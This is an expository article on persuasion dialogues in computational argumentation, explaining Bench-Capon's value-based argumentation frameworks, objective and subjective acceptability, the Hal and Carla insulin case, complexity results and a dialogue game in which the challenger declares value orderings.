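# Persuasion dialogues between agents with different value orderings

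## What is a persuasion dialogue between agents that rank values differently?

A persuasion dialogue is a rule-governed exchange in which one party, the defender, tries to get another, the challenger, to accept a claim. The claim may be about what is true or what someone should do. Computational argumentation is the branch of artificial intelligence that models reasoning as an exchange of arguments. Its researchers have paid special attention to dialogues about what to do between agents, human or artificial, that care about the same values but rank them differently. A value here is a good, such as life, property or fairness, that an action can promote or demote. An agent's value ordering is its ranking of those goods by importance.

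A dispute over taxation in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) shows this structure in its simplest form. One side wants to raise taxes to promote social equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Each side accepts that the other's policy would have its intended effect, and each values both equality and enterprise. They disagree only about which matters more, so no further fact about taxes would settle the dispute. In an earlier version of the example, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), Bench-Capon points out that a supporter of the tax rise can even accept the opposing argument and say that enterprise does deserve reward, "but not at the expense of equality". Opponents in real tax debates usually also disagree about what a tax change would do, but the example leaves that out to isolate the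 disagreement about ranking.

### Persuading a particular audience

Bench-Capon took the idea from Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher of law. When people oppose each other over a decision, Perelman wrote, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation". They disagree about which rule applies, which ends count, what the values mean and how to read the facts. He had the courtroom in mind, where both parties may present sound arguments and the judge still has to prefer one and justify that preference to the parties, fellow judges and the public.

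In *Justice and Justification*, Perelman (1965) recalls that twenty years earlier he had considered the value at the base of any normative system "utterly arbitrary and logically indeterminate". He changed his mind after working for ten years with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca on how people actually reason about values. They never found the special logic of value judgments they were looking for, but they did find an older study of argument, in Aristotle and the ancient treatises on rhetoric, which they came to see as the complement of formal proof. Unlike a proof, which deals with statements that are true or false, a justification deals with an action, a choice or a claim, and it works by answering actual or possible criticisms of it.

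Whether a justification succeeds therefore depends on who is listening. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca write in *The New Rhetoric* (1969) that argumentation is "relative to the audience to be influenced". They call an argument persuasive if it claims validity only for a particular audience, and convincing if it aims at the assent of every rational being. The dictionary entry *Persuade, Convince*, from the French research laboratory ICAR, notes that this distinction is stipulated and that ordinary speakers use the two words interchangeably. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca also observe that most audiences share most values and differ chiefly in how they rank them, which matters more for the later formal work. On Perelman's account, which ICAR's *Values 1* summarises, people can only rank conflicting values; they can't discard one as false, as they can with one of two contradictory statements of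 fact. The formal literature adopted this idea and uses the word "audience" to mean a value ordering.

The philosopher John Searle thought that people would still disagree about what to do even if everyone were fully informed and perfectly rational. *Value-based Argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021) builds on his reason. Beliefs about the present and the past have to fit the one world there is, so a question of fact has a right answer. In deciding what to do, people try to make the world fit their desires, and many futures are open to them. Someone who prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate has made no mistake, and on this view neither has someone who prefers equality to economic growth. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also cite the US Supreme Court, which decided almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018 by five votes to four. This is good evidence that able and well-informed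 people go on disagreeing, but weaker evidence that value orderings are the cause, since judges also differ over how to read statutes and precedents. A philosopher who believes in a single correct ranking of values will reject Searle's conclusion, but the models don't depend on it. They assume only that the agents rank values differently and that neither can prove the other wrong.

### Persuasion, deliberation and negotiation

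The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published the usual classification of dialogues in 1995. It sorts dialogues into types by their starting situation, the goal the parties share and each party's own goals (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton, 2013, *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues*). Three of these types matter for disputes about action.

| Dialogue | Starting situation | Shared goal | Individual goals |
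|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The parties hold conflicting views | To resolve the conflict by argument | The defender wants to win the challenger over; the challenger wants to test the claim or resist it |
| Deliberation | The parties do not know which action is best for them jointly | To agree on an action | Everyone wants the option that is best for the group |
| Negotiation | Interests conflict, but the parties need to cooperate | To make a deal | Each party wants the best terms for itself |

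The tax dispute could arise in any of the three types of dialogue. A campaigner trying to win a sceptical voter over to higher taxes is engaged in persuasion. Ministers who have to set next year's rate together are deliberating. If two coalition parties trade a tax rise for a cut in regulation, they are negotiating, and the bargain can succeed without either party accepting any of the other's arguments. Work on value orderings uses both persuasion and deliberation dialogues, where the aim is for participants to accept arguments.

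Persuasion over action is harder to tell apart from deliberation than the table suggests. Many public debates look like deliberation because they concern an action, such as a ban on selling violent video games to minors. But the people debating usually have no power to take the action, so Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton class such debates as persuasion over action. In 1998 Walton seems to have doubted that persuasion could be about actions, but by 2006 he was treating a dispute over whether tipping is a good policy as persuasion.

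Persuasion and deliberation differ most sharply in whose preferences count. In persuasion, the challenger's do. As Atkinson and Bench-Capon observe, the arguments that convinced the defender may be useless because they may fail under the challenger's value ordering, and the defender often has to find out what that ordering is. In deliberation, nobody's ordering has priority, and part of the task is to find one that everyone can accept.

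Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton illustrate this with three colleagues choosing a restaurant. Harry wants Thai food, George wants the cheapest good meal, and Jane wants food that is both good and healthy. In the persuasion version, Harry proposes the Thai restaurant and has to show the other two that it meets their own preferences. He tells them that a colleague praised the food, that Thai dishes contain plenty of vegetables, and that even with a ten-dollar taxi fare the evening would cost no more than at the Italian restaurant. Both give in. In the deliberation version, no one argues for a proposal of their own. The three settle on good food, atmosphere and wine as their criteria, find that the Thai and Italian restaurants both qualify, and choose the Italian one because it is closer. Each colleague's tastes are the same in both versions, but the group chooses different restaurants. The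 conversations were invented to clarify the concepts and are not evidence of how diners behave. Walton similarly cautions that all the dialogue types in the typology are normative models, which a real conversation need not match exactly.

### The practical argument scheme

Arguments about action are looser than proofs. Atkinson and Bench-Capon borrow an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny: I am to be in London at 4.15; if I catch the 2.30 train I will be there at 4.15; so I will catch the 2.30 train. Both premises can be true and the conclusion can still be poor, because an earlier train may be safer, the journey may have unwelcome consequences, or I may have something better to do than go to London.

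Walton had already described patterns of practical reasoning that link an action to a goal, together with "critical questions" that anyone may use to challenge an argument of that pattern. One of his questions is whether there are other ways of reaching the goal. If the answer is yes, the pattern offers no means of saying which way is better, because it contains no reason for wanting the goal in the first place. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and their colleagues added that reason in the form of a value. In the version that Atkinson and Bench-Capon give, a practical argument has five parts:

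- in the present circumstances,
- we should perform a certain action,
- to bring about new circumstances,
- which achieve a goal,
- and thereby promote a value.

The argument for higher taxes fits the scheme as follows. Incomes are very unequal (circumstances), so the government should raise income tax on high earners (action). After-tax incomes will then be closer together (new circumstances), which narrows the gap between rich and poor (goal) and promotes equality (value). The goal is a state of affairs that people can check for. The value explains why anyone wants it, and it applies across situations. *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013), a survey of the field, treats this generality as one of the features that distinguish values from norms and attitudes, which usually concern specific actions or situations.

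The scheme comes with seventeen critical questions, sixteen from the original work and one that Atkinson and Bench-Capon added later. Some are factual, such as whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action would have the stated consequences. An opponent might reply to the tax argument that high earners would move their income abroad and the gap would stay as it was. Other questions bring in further values by asking whether the action has a side effect that demotes another value, or rules out a different action that would promote one. An opponent using these questions accepts the claimed effect on incomes but answers that a tax rise discourages people from starting businesses, or that it rules out a tax cut that would encourage them.

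The challenger can also ask whether the value is legitimate at all. Bench-Capon sets that question aside and assumes that all parties regard every value in the dispute as worth promoting, so his model excludes someone who thinks equality has no worth. This restriction is significant but reasonable for a theory of how people who share values can still disagree.

### Attack and defeat

Bench-Capon starts from the argumentation framework that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995 to work out which arguments an agent should accept, given all the objections. The framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. It ignores the arguments' content. One can draw it as a diagram with arguments as points and attacks as arrows.

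Acceptance then depends on a few definitions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. The set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member attacks the attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. It represents a coherent position that a person could hold against all objections.

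Let A be the argument for raising taxes and B the argument for lowering them. The government cannot do both, so A and B attack each other, and the set {A, B} is not conflict-free. The set {A} is admissible because A attacks its only attacker, and {B} is admissible for the same reason. Dung's framework therefore has two preferred extensions, {A} and {B}. Either position is defensible, and the framework provides no basis for choosing between them.

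Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation framework supplies the missing element. It has five components:

- a finite set of arguments;
- the attacks between them;
- a set of values;
- a function, *val*, that assigns to each argument the value it promotes;
- the set of possible audiences, that is, of value orderings.

Attacks stay the same for everyone. Whether an attack succeeds depends on the agent who is judging, and a successful attack is a defeat:

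> A defeats B for an agent if and only if A attacks B and the agent does not rank *val*(B) above *val*(A).

An attack fails for an agent only if the agent ranks the attacked argument's value strictly higher than the attacker's. It therefore succeeds if the two arguments have the same value, or if the agent has no preference between their values. The definitions of a conflict-free set, an admissible set and a preferred extension stay the same, except that attacks that fail for the agent no longer count.

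Suppose an agent ranks equality above enterprise. A's attack on B succeeds because the agent does not rank enterprise above equality. B's attack on A fails because the agent ranks A's value above B's. The agent's only preferred extension is therefore {A}, which means raising taxes. For an agent with the opposite ordering, it is {B}. Each agent now has a reason for their choice and can see exactly where the other's reasoning differs. Adding values to the framework doesn't help an agent who has not ranked the two, because both attacks succeed and the original dilemma remains.

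The result also depends on which attacks the model includes. Suppose B is only the claim that taxing high earners discourages enterprise, which deserves encouragement, and someone raises it as an objection to A. Then B attacks A, but A does not attack B. For the agent who puts equality first, the attack fails, nothing defeats B, and the preferred extension is {A, B}. This agent supports the tax rise and still accepts B as a sound consideration that equality outweighs, which is the attitude Bench-Capon described in his earlier paper. If A and B attacked each other, the same agent would have to reject B. The definitions don't determine which diagram is right for a given dispute, so whoever builds the model has to decide.

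In larger frameworks the procedure is the same. One deletes the attacks that fail for the agent, accepts every argument that has no remaining attacker, removes the arguments that these defeat, and repeats. Bench-Capon proves that this gives exactly one non-empty preferred extension, provided that the agent ranks all the values and no circle of attacks consists of arguments that share a single value. In a circle with at least two values, some argument attacks one with a higher-ranked value, so that attack fails and the circle breaks. Some arguments in larger frameworks are acceptable under every ordering, which is impossible when there are only two arguments with different values and each attacks the other.

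Bench-Capon treats fact as a value and requires every agent to rank it first. Otherwise, an agent could engage in wishful thinking, dismissing an inconvenient fact by ranking equality above it. If it is established that high earners would shift their income abroad and leave the gap unchanged, the argument from this fact defeats A however the agent ranks equality and enterprise.

### What the basic model takes for granted

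In the model, the parties share all the arguments, agree on which attacks which, and differ only in how they order values. This makes the effect of the ordering easy to see, but it leaves out much of what people do when they talk, such as sharing new information and arguments. Harry did not know about the taxi fare until George mentioned it, and a voter may never have heard the best argument for a policy they oppose.

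Each argument also promotes only one value, a condition that *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) states explicitly. A tax rise that pays for hospitals promotes both equality and health. One can split the case for it into two arguments, but the defeat rule compares values one pair at a time, so two lower-ranked values can never together outweigh a higher one. The rule also ignores amounts. For an agent who ranks equality first, an objection based on an enormous loss of enterprise cannot defeat an argument based on a tiny gain in equality. Many people who say equality matters more to them than enterprise would probably refuse that trade.

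Finally, each agent's value ordering stays fixed throughout the dialogue. In the 2019 paper the ordering is a complete ranking, so two values allow two orderings, three allow six and five allow 120. The assumption that orderings are fixed is the hardest to reconcile with the model's philosophical sources. Searle held that practical reasoning can produce preferences as well as start from them, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept that when no argument suits the challenger's ordering, the defender must first try to change that ordering. The formalism as it stands has no move for this, because arguments cannot attack an ordering. Atkinson and Wyner describe an extension by Sanjay Modgil in which arguments can attack attacks, which lets the parties argue about their preferences too.

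## When must agents accept the same argument despite different value orderings?

In the tax dispute, where each argument attacks the other, the two sides accept no argument in common. With more arguments in play, agents with opposite value orderings may find that they both have to accept the same one. Bench-Capon sorts the arguments in a framework by how they fare across all the possible orderings:

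- An argument is objectively acceptable if it belongs to the preferred extension under every ordering.
- It is subjectively acceptable if it belongs to the preferred extension under some orderings but not others.
- It is indefensible if it belongs to the preferred extension under none.

An argument is "objectively" acceptable if it is accepted in a particular framework however the values are ordered, though a new argument might still defeat it. Bench-Capon and Dunne (2002), in *Value Based Argumentation Frameworks*, compare such arguments to those that Perelman thought would persuade a universal audience, meaning everyone who understands the reasons.

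An argument that nothing attacks is trivially objectively acceptable, but some attacked arguments are objectively acceptable too. Suppose that x promotes equality while y and z promote enterprise, and that x attacks y, y attacks z and z attacks x. Dung's framework, which ignores values, accepts none of them because nobody can defend any of the three without contradicting themselves. An agent who puts equality first ignores z's attack and accepts x. An agent who puts enterprise first ignores x's attack on y, so they accept y and reject z. Since only z attacks x, this agent accepts x too.

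They agree because someone who cares most about enterprise has an enterprise-based reason to reject z. More generally, for any objection, some ordering ranks the objection's value first, and under that ordering only an argument with the same value can defeat it. Every objection to an objectively acceptable argument must therefore have an answer that shares the objection's value. If no two arguments with the same value attack each other, no such answers exist. Nofal, Dunne and Atkinson prove in *Towards Average-Case Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation* that the only objectively acceptable arguments are then those that nothing attacks, and that all the rest are subjectively acceptable.

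### Two cycles of four arguments

Let a attack b, b attack c, c attack d, and d attack a. Without values, this cycle has two preferred extensions, {a, c} and {b, d}. With two values, the result depends on how the values are distributed around the cycle.

Suppose first that a and c promote life, while b and d promote property. If life ranks higher, b's attack on c and d's attack on a both fail. Nothing then defeats a or c, and between them they defeat b and d, so the preferred extension is {a, c}. If property ranks higher, the attacks by a and c fail instead, and the preferred extension is {b, d}, so the two agents accept no argument in common.

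Now let a and b promote life, while c and d promote property. If life ranks higher, d's attack on a fails, so a stands and defeats b, which has the same value. With b defeated, c stands and defeats d. If property ranks higher, b's attack on c fails, so c stands and defeats d. With d defeated, a stands and defeats b. Agents with either ordering therefore accept {a, c}, so a and c are objectively acceptable, and b and d are indefensible.

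### One preferred extension per ordering

In each of these cases, an ordering produced a single preferred extension. This always happens when an agent ranks all the values and the framework has no cycle of arguments that share one value. Dunne's *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation* gives a short proof that no cycle remains once the failed attacks are removed. A successful attack always targets an argument whose value ranks the same as or lower than the attacker's. The rank therefore can't rise anywhere along a cycle of successful attacks, and it can't fall either, because the cycle returns to its start. All the arguments in the cycle would then share a value, which the framework rules out.

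Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, give two labelling rules for finding the extension. An argument is IN if all the arguments that still attack it are OUT, so an argument with no remaining attackers is IN at once. An argument is OUT if at least one argument that still attacks it is IN.

The arguments labelled IN form the preferred extension. In a finite framework without cycles, tracing the attacks backwards always leads to an argument that nothing attacks, so the rules can label every argument. Each label is determined by earlier ones, so the preferred extension is unique. The computation needed grows in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks.

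Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over a city development project. Arguments p and q are about sustainability, r and s are about the economy, and t and u are about traffic. p attacks s and t, q attacks p, r attacks s, s attacks q, and u attacks r.

| Value ordering, highest first | Preferred extension |
|---|---|
| Sustainability, economy, traffic | q, r, t, u |
| Sustainability, traffic, economy | q, s, t, u |
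| Economy, sustainability, traffic | q, r, t, u |
| Economy, traffic, sustainability | q, r, t, u |
| Traffic, sustainability, economy | q, s, t, u |
| Traffic, economy, sustainability | p, s, t, u |

Both t and u appear in every row. Nothing attacks u, but p attacks t. Since q attacks p and has the same value, p can survive only if s defeats q, which requires the economy to rank above sustainability. And s can survive r's attack only if u defeats r, which requires traffic to rank above the economy. Anyone who accepts p therefore ranks traffic above sustainability, so p's attack on t fails.

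The table also contains a weaker kind of agreement. Argument r appears exactly when the economy ranks above traffic, so people who share that one preference agree about r wherever they place sustainability. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2005), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, extend the idea to people who have ranked only some of the values. Two such people have "grounds for agreement" over an argument if each could complete their ranking so as to accept it, or if neither could. Otherwise they are "at issue". People with grounds for agreement need not complete their rankings the same way, since they may disagree about a pair of values that doesn't affect the argument.

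In the city case, someone who is sure only that traffic outranks the economy could still come to accept p. Someone who is sure only that sustainability outranks the economy could not, so these two are at issue over p. Grounds for agreement do not guarantee that two people will both accept an argument, because either may still complete the ranking in a way that rules it out.

### Counting back along the attacks

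When the attacks form a simple line, it isn't necessary to check every value ordering. Bench-Capon defines a chain as a series of arguments with the same value in which each argument after the first is attacked only by its predecessor. Because the arguments share a value, every attack within the chain succeeds, so acceptance alternates. If the first argument is accepted, so are the third and fifth, and if it is rejected, the second and fourth are accepted.

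To find an argument's status, one traces the attacks on it backwards, starting with its own chain, then moving to a chain with a different value whose last argument attacks the first argument of that chain, and so on. The tracing can stop as soon as a value recurs. For example, suppose a property argument attacks a life argument and is itself attacked by a second life argument. If life ranks higher, the property argument's attack fails. If property ranks higher, the second life argument's attack on the property argument fails. Either way, the second life argument makes no difference to the first.

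The parity theorem then determines the status by counting, provided that no cycle consists only of arguments with the same value and no argument has more than one attacker.

- If any chain behind the argument's own chain has an odd number of arguments, the argument is subjectively acceptable.
- If all the chains behind it are even and the argument has an odd position in its own chain, it is objectively acceptable.
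- If all the chains behind it are even and the argument has an even position in its own chain, it is indefensible.

If the first argument in an even chain is accepted, the last is defeated and cannot defeat any other argument. If the first argument in an odd chain is accepted, the last is accepted too, and under some value orderings it defeats the first argument of the next chain. In the second four-argument cycle, the even chain c, d precedes the chain that starts with a, so a is objectively acceptable. In the first cycle, every chain has a single argument, so all four arguments are subjectively acceptable.

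The theorem also guarantees some agreement in any cycle that has an odd number of arguments and exactly two values. The chains in such a cycle alternate between the two values, so there must be an even number of them. If every chain had an odd number of arguments, the cycle's total would be even. At least one chain must therefore have an even number, and the argument just after it is objectively acceptable. In Dung's framework, no argument in such a cycle is acceptable.

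With three values, an even chain immediately before an argument no longer guarantees that the argument is acceptable under every ordering. Bench-Capon describes a cycle of two blue, three red and two green arguments. The first blue argument follows the even green chain, but the odd red chain precedes the green one, so the argument is only subjectively acceptable and is rejected under one of the six orderings. The paper gives that ordering as green, red, blue, but the definition of defeat yields red, green, blue.

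The assumption that each argument has only one attacker fails in most frameworks. When an argument has several attackers, a value ordering that rules out one of them may also rule out the argument that defends against another. Counting along a single line of attacks cannot detect this.

### Hal and Carla

Bench-Capon applies the theory to a case that the legal scholars Jules Coleman and George Christie had discussed. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he falls into a coma, he hurries to the house of Carla, another diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The questions are whether he was justified and whether he owes her compensation.

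Coleman's analysis needs three arguments:

- A (life): Hal was justified, because a person may use someone else's property to save their own life.
- B (property): It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. B attacks A.
- C (property): If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. C attacks B.

B and C both rest on property, so C defeats B under either ordering. Nothing attacks C, and with B defeated, no objection to A remains. Everyone therefore accepts A and C, so Hal may take the insulin but has to pay for it.

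Christie did not want to insist on payment, so he added a fourth argument:

- D (life): Hal could take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, because no one should die of poverty. If a poor Hal would owe nothing, a richer Hal should owe nothing either. D attacks C.

An agent who ranks property first ignores D's attack and accepts A, C and D. An agent who ranks life first accepts D and rejects C, so nothing defeats B. B still cannot defeat A for this agent, who accepts A, B and D. A is therefore still objectively acceptable, but acceptance of C, the duty to compensate, now depends on the ordering. In Dung's framework, A would be rejected because D removes its only defence. Here Christie can use D without losing A because the two arguments have the same value, and the line of argument behind A stops where that value recurs.

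Someone who wants to insist on compensation might answer Christie as follows:

- E (property): Poverty is no defence to theft, since prosecutors charge starving people who steal food. E attacks D, and A attacks E.

This achieves nothing. The people who reject compensation are those who rank life first, and for them a property argument cannot defeat D. Those who rank property first accepted C already. Only another argument from life could help:

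- F (life): Hal is endangering Carla's life. F attacks A. C attacks F, because proper compensation would remove the danger.

The framework now has seven attacks: A on E, B on A, C on B and F, D on C, E on D, and F on A.

If life ranks above property, the attacks by B on A, C on F and E on D fail. Nothing else attacks D or F, so both are IN. F defeats A, and D defeats C. With A OUT, nothing defeats E, and with C OUT, nothing defeats B. The preferred extension is {B, D, E, F}.

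If property ranks above life, A's attack on E and D's attack on C fail. C and E are therefore IN. C defeats B and F, and E defeats D. Since B and F are OUT, nothing defeats A. The preferred extension is {A, C, E}.

Although A rests on the importance of life, only agents who rank property above life accept it. Agents who rank life first reject it because of the danger to Carla. The only objectively acceptable argument is now E, so both agents accept that poverty is no defence to theft, but they still disagree about whether Hal was justified.

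### Adding the facts

In most descriptions of the case, Hal checks that Carla has plenty of insulin before he takes any. This gives argument G, which attacks F. The value of G is fact, which every agent must rank first. If Carla has insulin to spare, she is in no danger, however highly an agent ranks life.

G therefore defeats F for everyone. An agent who ranks life above property now accepts {A, B, D, G}, and an agent with the opposite preference accepts {A, C, E, G}. Both agree that Hal was justified and disagree only about whether he has to compensate Carla.

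Suppose, though, that nobody knows how much insulin Carla has. Argument H is that she does not have enough. G and H attack each other, and both have the value "fact", so no ordering of values ranks one above the other. Each ordering therefore has two preferred extensions.

| Ordering below fact | If Carla has plenty | If Carla is short |
|---|---|---|
| Life above property | A, B, D, G | B, D, E, F, H |
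| Property above life | A, C, E, G | A, C, E, H |

Bench-Capon leaves E out of the top right set, although nothing defeats it once A is gone. A fails in only one of the four cases, but in his view that is enough for a determined challenger, who may choose whichever uncertain fact suits them. The defender cannot choose, so can be sure of success only with an argument that belongs to all four sets, and no argument does. The parties should therefore settle the factual question before they argue about values. Requiring an argument to belong to all four sets is demanding because the model cannot represent how likely it is that Carla is short, so a remote possibility helps the challenger as much as a serious one.

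The verdict also depends on how the modeller represents the attacks between arguments. In an earlier treatment of the case by Bench-Capon, the argument that Hal's need justified him is indefensible, and Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it. In a third version, from Dunne and Bench-Capon's *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, both orderings support taking the insulin, because the actual threat to Hal's life overrides the merely potential threat to Carla's. All three versions use the values life and property, but their arguments and attacks differ, especially in how they treat the danger to Carla. How to treat that danger is a moral judgement that the value ordering does not capture. Two people who model the case differently can therefore each find an argument objectively acceptable that the other rejects.

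### How hard it is to find common ground

With two values, finding the objectively acceptable arguments means running the labelling procedure twice, once for each ordering. With n values there are n! orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten values and about 1.3 trillion for fifteen.

Dunne and Bench-Capon showed in 2004 that a quick general method is unlikely to exist. Deciding whether an argument is acceptable under at least one ordering is NP-complete. A suitable ordering is easy to check, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case, and such a method would also solve many other problems that have resisted efficient solution. Deciding whether an argument is acceptable under every ordering is co-NP-complete. A single ordering under which the argument fails proves that the answer is no, and that ordering is easy to check.

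The proof builds on the four-argument cycle with alternating values. It starts from a standard hard problem, deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied, where a clause is a condition such as "x or y or not z". Each variable becomes a four-argument cycle with two values of its own. Ranking one value above the other selects one pair of arguments in the cycle, representing true, and the opposite ranking selects the other pair, representing false. Each clause becomes an argument that attacks one final argument, and the arguments in the cycles attack the clauses they satisfy. The final argument is then acceptable under some ordering exactly when the formula has a solution.

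Finding which disagreement over values determines whether an argument is acceptable is even harder. Dunne and Bench-Capon call an ordered pair of values critical for an argument if some ordering that ranks the first value above the second makes the argument acceptable, and no ordering that ranks the second above the first does. In the city dispute, the pair (traffic, economy) is critical for p. Testing whether a pair is critical is complete for the class DP, which combines an NP question with a co-NP one, and they conclude that the effort is "likely to be not well spent".

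Later work looked for restrictions that would make the two basic questions easier. Both stay hard even if the attacks form a tree, because ranking one argument's value higher also strengthens every other argument with that value, however far apart they are. Kim and colleagues therefore looked at how many arguments share a value. With one argument per value the answer is trivial, and with three the questions were already known to be hard. Under the usual assumption that P and NP differ, they disproved a conjecture that two would be easy. The questions stay hard even if the whole framework contains only one attack between arguments with the same value.

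Some restricted cases do have efficient methods:

- At most two arguments share any value, and the arguments divide into two groups with no attacks inside either group. Kim and colleagues solve this case in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the framework's size.
- The diagram is close to a tree even after one adds a line between every two arguments that share a value. They solve this case in linear time.
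- The conflicts between values form a tree with little branching. Dunne draws a graph with the values as points and an arrow wherever an argument with one value attacks an argument with another, and gives a polynomial-time method for such trees.

Even when the value graph is a tree with many branches, Dunne's method has to consider at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases for n values, or 16,384 for fifteen. For value graphs slightly more complex than trees, the problem is as hard as it is in general.

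The worst cases may also be uncommon. Nofal and colleagues wrote an algorithm that puts each value first in turn and ranks further values only if the argument's status is not yet determined. They tested it on randomly generated frameworks, including 428 with nine values and between nine and twenty arguments. On these it examined about six orderings on average, where an exhaustive search examines 362,880, and it took about a tenth of a second instead of 46 seconds. At the same speed, an exhaustive search would take about eight minutes for ten values and more than five years for fifteen. However, the new algorithm's worst case is no better than the exhaustive search, and real disputes may not resemble random frameworks. Another practical method is to translate the question into a logical formula and solve it with existing software. Dunne's *Propositional Encodings of Value-based Argumentation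 Questions* does this for subjective acceptability.

The problem is much easier when the dispute is between particular people. Dunne and Bench-Capon point out that a legal case or a political decision involves few audiences, even when it involves many values. Anyone who knows the parties' orderings can run the labelling procedure once for each ordering and compare the results. A speaker who does not know the listener's ordering has the hard problem of finding an argument that will succeed under any ordering.

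## How does a persuasion dialogue run when the listener sets the value ordering?

A speaker who does not know the listener's value ordering can learn it during the conversation. *Agreeing to Differ* (Bench-Capon, 2002) sketches a dialogue game in which one player defends a claim and the other challenges it. The challenger decides during play which values outrank which.

### The game without values

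Bench-Capon starts from a game that he and Dunne had designed for Dung's frameworks, in which every attack succeeds. The defender states an argument, and the challenger tries to show that nobody can defend it. The players have three moves:

- COUNTER: either player attacks the argument that the opponent has just played.
- BACKUP: a challenger with no attack left on the latest argument returns to an earlier argument of the defender's and attacks it in another way.
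- RETRACT: a defender who is stuck returns to the original claim and tries again, but may not rebuild the same set of supporting arguments.

Neither player may use an argument if one already in play attacks it. The defender wins by building a preferred extension that contains the claim, and the challenger wins if the defender cannot do so.

Suppose that Y and Z both attack a claim X. U and V attack Y, W attacks Z, and V and W attack each other. A game might go as follows:

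1. The defender claims X. The challenger attacks it with Y, and the defender answers with V.
2. The challenger has no usable attack on V, so plays BACKUP and attacks X with Z.
3. Only W could answer Z, but V attacks W. The defender has to play RETRACT.
4. The challenger attacks X with Y again. This time the defender answers with U, which nothing attacks.
5. The challenger plays BACKUP with Z, and the defender answers with W. The challenger cannot reply with V, because W attacks it, so the defender wins.

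V was an adequate answer to Y, but it ruled out the only answer to Z. RETRACT lets a defender recover from such a mistake.

Winning this game shows that X belongs to a defensible position, but it does not amount to persuading anyone, because the challenger may hold a different position that is just as defensible. In the tax dispute, the argument for a tax rise attacks the argument for a cut, so the challenger cannot use that second argument. The defender of the rise therefore wins at once, as would a defender of the cut.

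A challenger who has ranked all the values normally has only one preferred extension. If the claim belongs to it, the challenger has no alternative position to defend and has to accept the claim.

### The VALUE move

Bench-Capon therefore adds a fourth move, VALUE, which lets the challenger declare that one value outranks another. If an argument attacks one with a different value, the challenger can cancel the attack by ranking the attacked argument's value higher. The challenger has reason to do this only when about to lose.

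The defender may not play VALUE, because the challenger is the one who has to be convinced. If the defender could play it, they could dismiss any objection based on property by ranking life above property. That would explain why the defender believes the claim but give the challenger no reason to believe it.

A declaration and anything that follows from it bind the challenger for the rest of the game. A challenger who ranks life above property and later ranks property above enterprise is also committed to ranking life above enterprise, and may not declare the opposite. Neither player may use an attack that fails under these preferences, so a challenger who ranks life above property gives up every property-based attack on a life-based argument. When a declaration cancels an attack, play returns to the argument under attack, and the attacking side has to find another way to attack it.

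Bench-Capon also bars a line of attacks from returning to a value after moving to another, which keeps the game short. If a property argument attacks a life argument, no later argument in that line may rest on life, since such an argument could not change the first argument's status under either ordering. The restriction applies only within a line, so a challenger who plays BACKUP can use the value again.

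### Hal and Carla, move by move

The dispute over Hal's use of Carla's insulin shows how much the challenger's choice of objection matters. Bench-Capon uses the six-argument version, which omits the facts about how much insulin Carla has.

| Argument | Value | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Life | Hal was justified, because he was saving his own life | E |
| B | Property | It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights | A |
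| C | Property | Compensation means that Hal does Carla no wrong | B, F |
| D | Life | No one should die of poverty, so Hal need not pay | C |
| E | Property | Poverty is no defence to theft | D |
| F | Life | Hal is endangering Carla's life | A |

Without values, the challenger wins. The defender claims A, the challenger attacks it with B or F, the defender answers with C, and the challenger attacks C with D. The defender needs E to defeat D, but its own claim, A, attacks E. The challenger would also lose if it were the defender. A attacks E, E attacks D, D attacks C, C attacks B and B attacks A, so defending any of these arguments eventually requires one that conflicts with it. The same is true of F, which can take B's place in the cycle.

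With values, suppose that the challenger opens with B and the defender again answers with C. B fails because the challenger can't counter C. The challenger can't use D, which would bring life back into the line. VALUE doesn't help either, since B and C both rest on property and no ordering cancels C's attack on B. Ranking life above property would cancel only B's attack on A, which is the challenger's own objection.

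Opening with F works better:

1. The defender claims A.
2. The challenger plays COUNTER with F. Both arguments rest on life, so the attack succeeds under either ordering.
3. The defender plays COUNTER with C, arguing that proper compensation would remove the danger to Carla.
4. The challenger plays VALUE and ranks life above property. C's attack on F now fails.
5. Play returns to F. Nothing but C attacks it, so the defender has no reply.

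Objection F succeeds because it concerns life, so the challenger can dismiss the property-based answer to it. The challenger cannot dismiss the answer to B in the same way, because both B and its answer are based on property, so B fails.

A challenger who has already opened with B can still play BACKUP and attack A with F. Bench-Capon calls this the correct response, but he doesn't spell out the change it requires to the value-free rules. C is already in play and attacks F, which would normally make F unusable. The new game must let the challenger use F anyway, since the challenger can make C's attack fail.

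The defender could still win by establishing that Carla has plenty of insulin, because the challenger can't use VALUE to cancel an attack that is based on fact.

### Persuading a determined challenger

A defender of a single claim can be sure of success if and only if the claim is objectively acceptable, meaning that it survives under every value ordering. If it fails under even one ordering, the challenger can defeat it by declaring the preferences in that ordering.

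Among the six arguments, only E, the claim that poverty is no defence to theft, is objectively acceptable. If the defender asserts E, the challenger can attack it with A, and the defender can respond by attacking A with F. A and F both rest on the value of life, so the challenger can't cancel F's attack by reordering the values. Ranking property above life would only cancel A's attack on E. The challenger therefore has to accept E.

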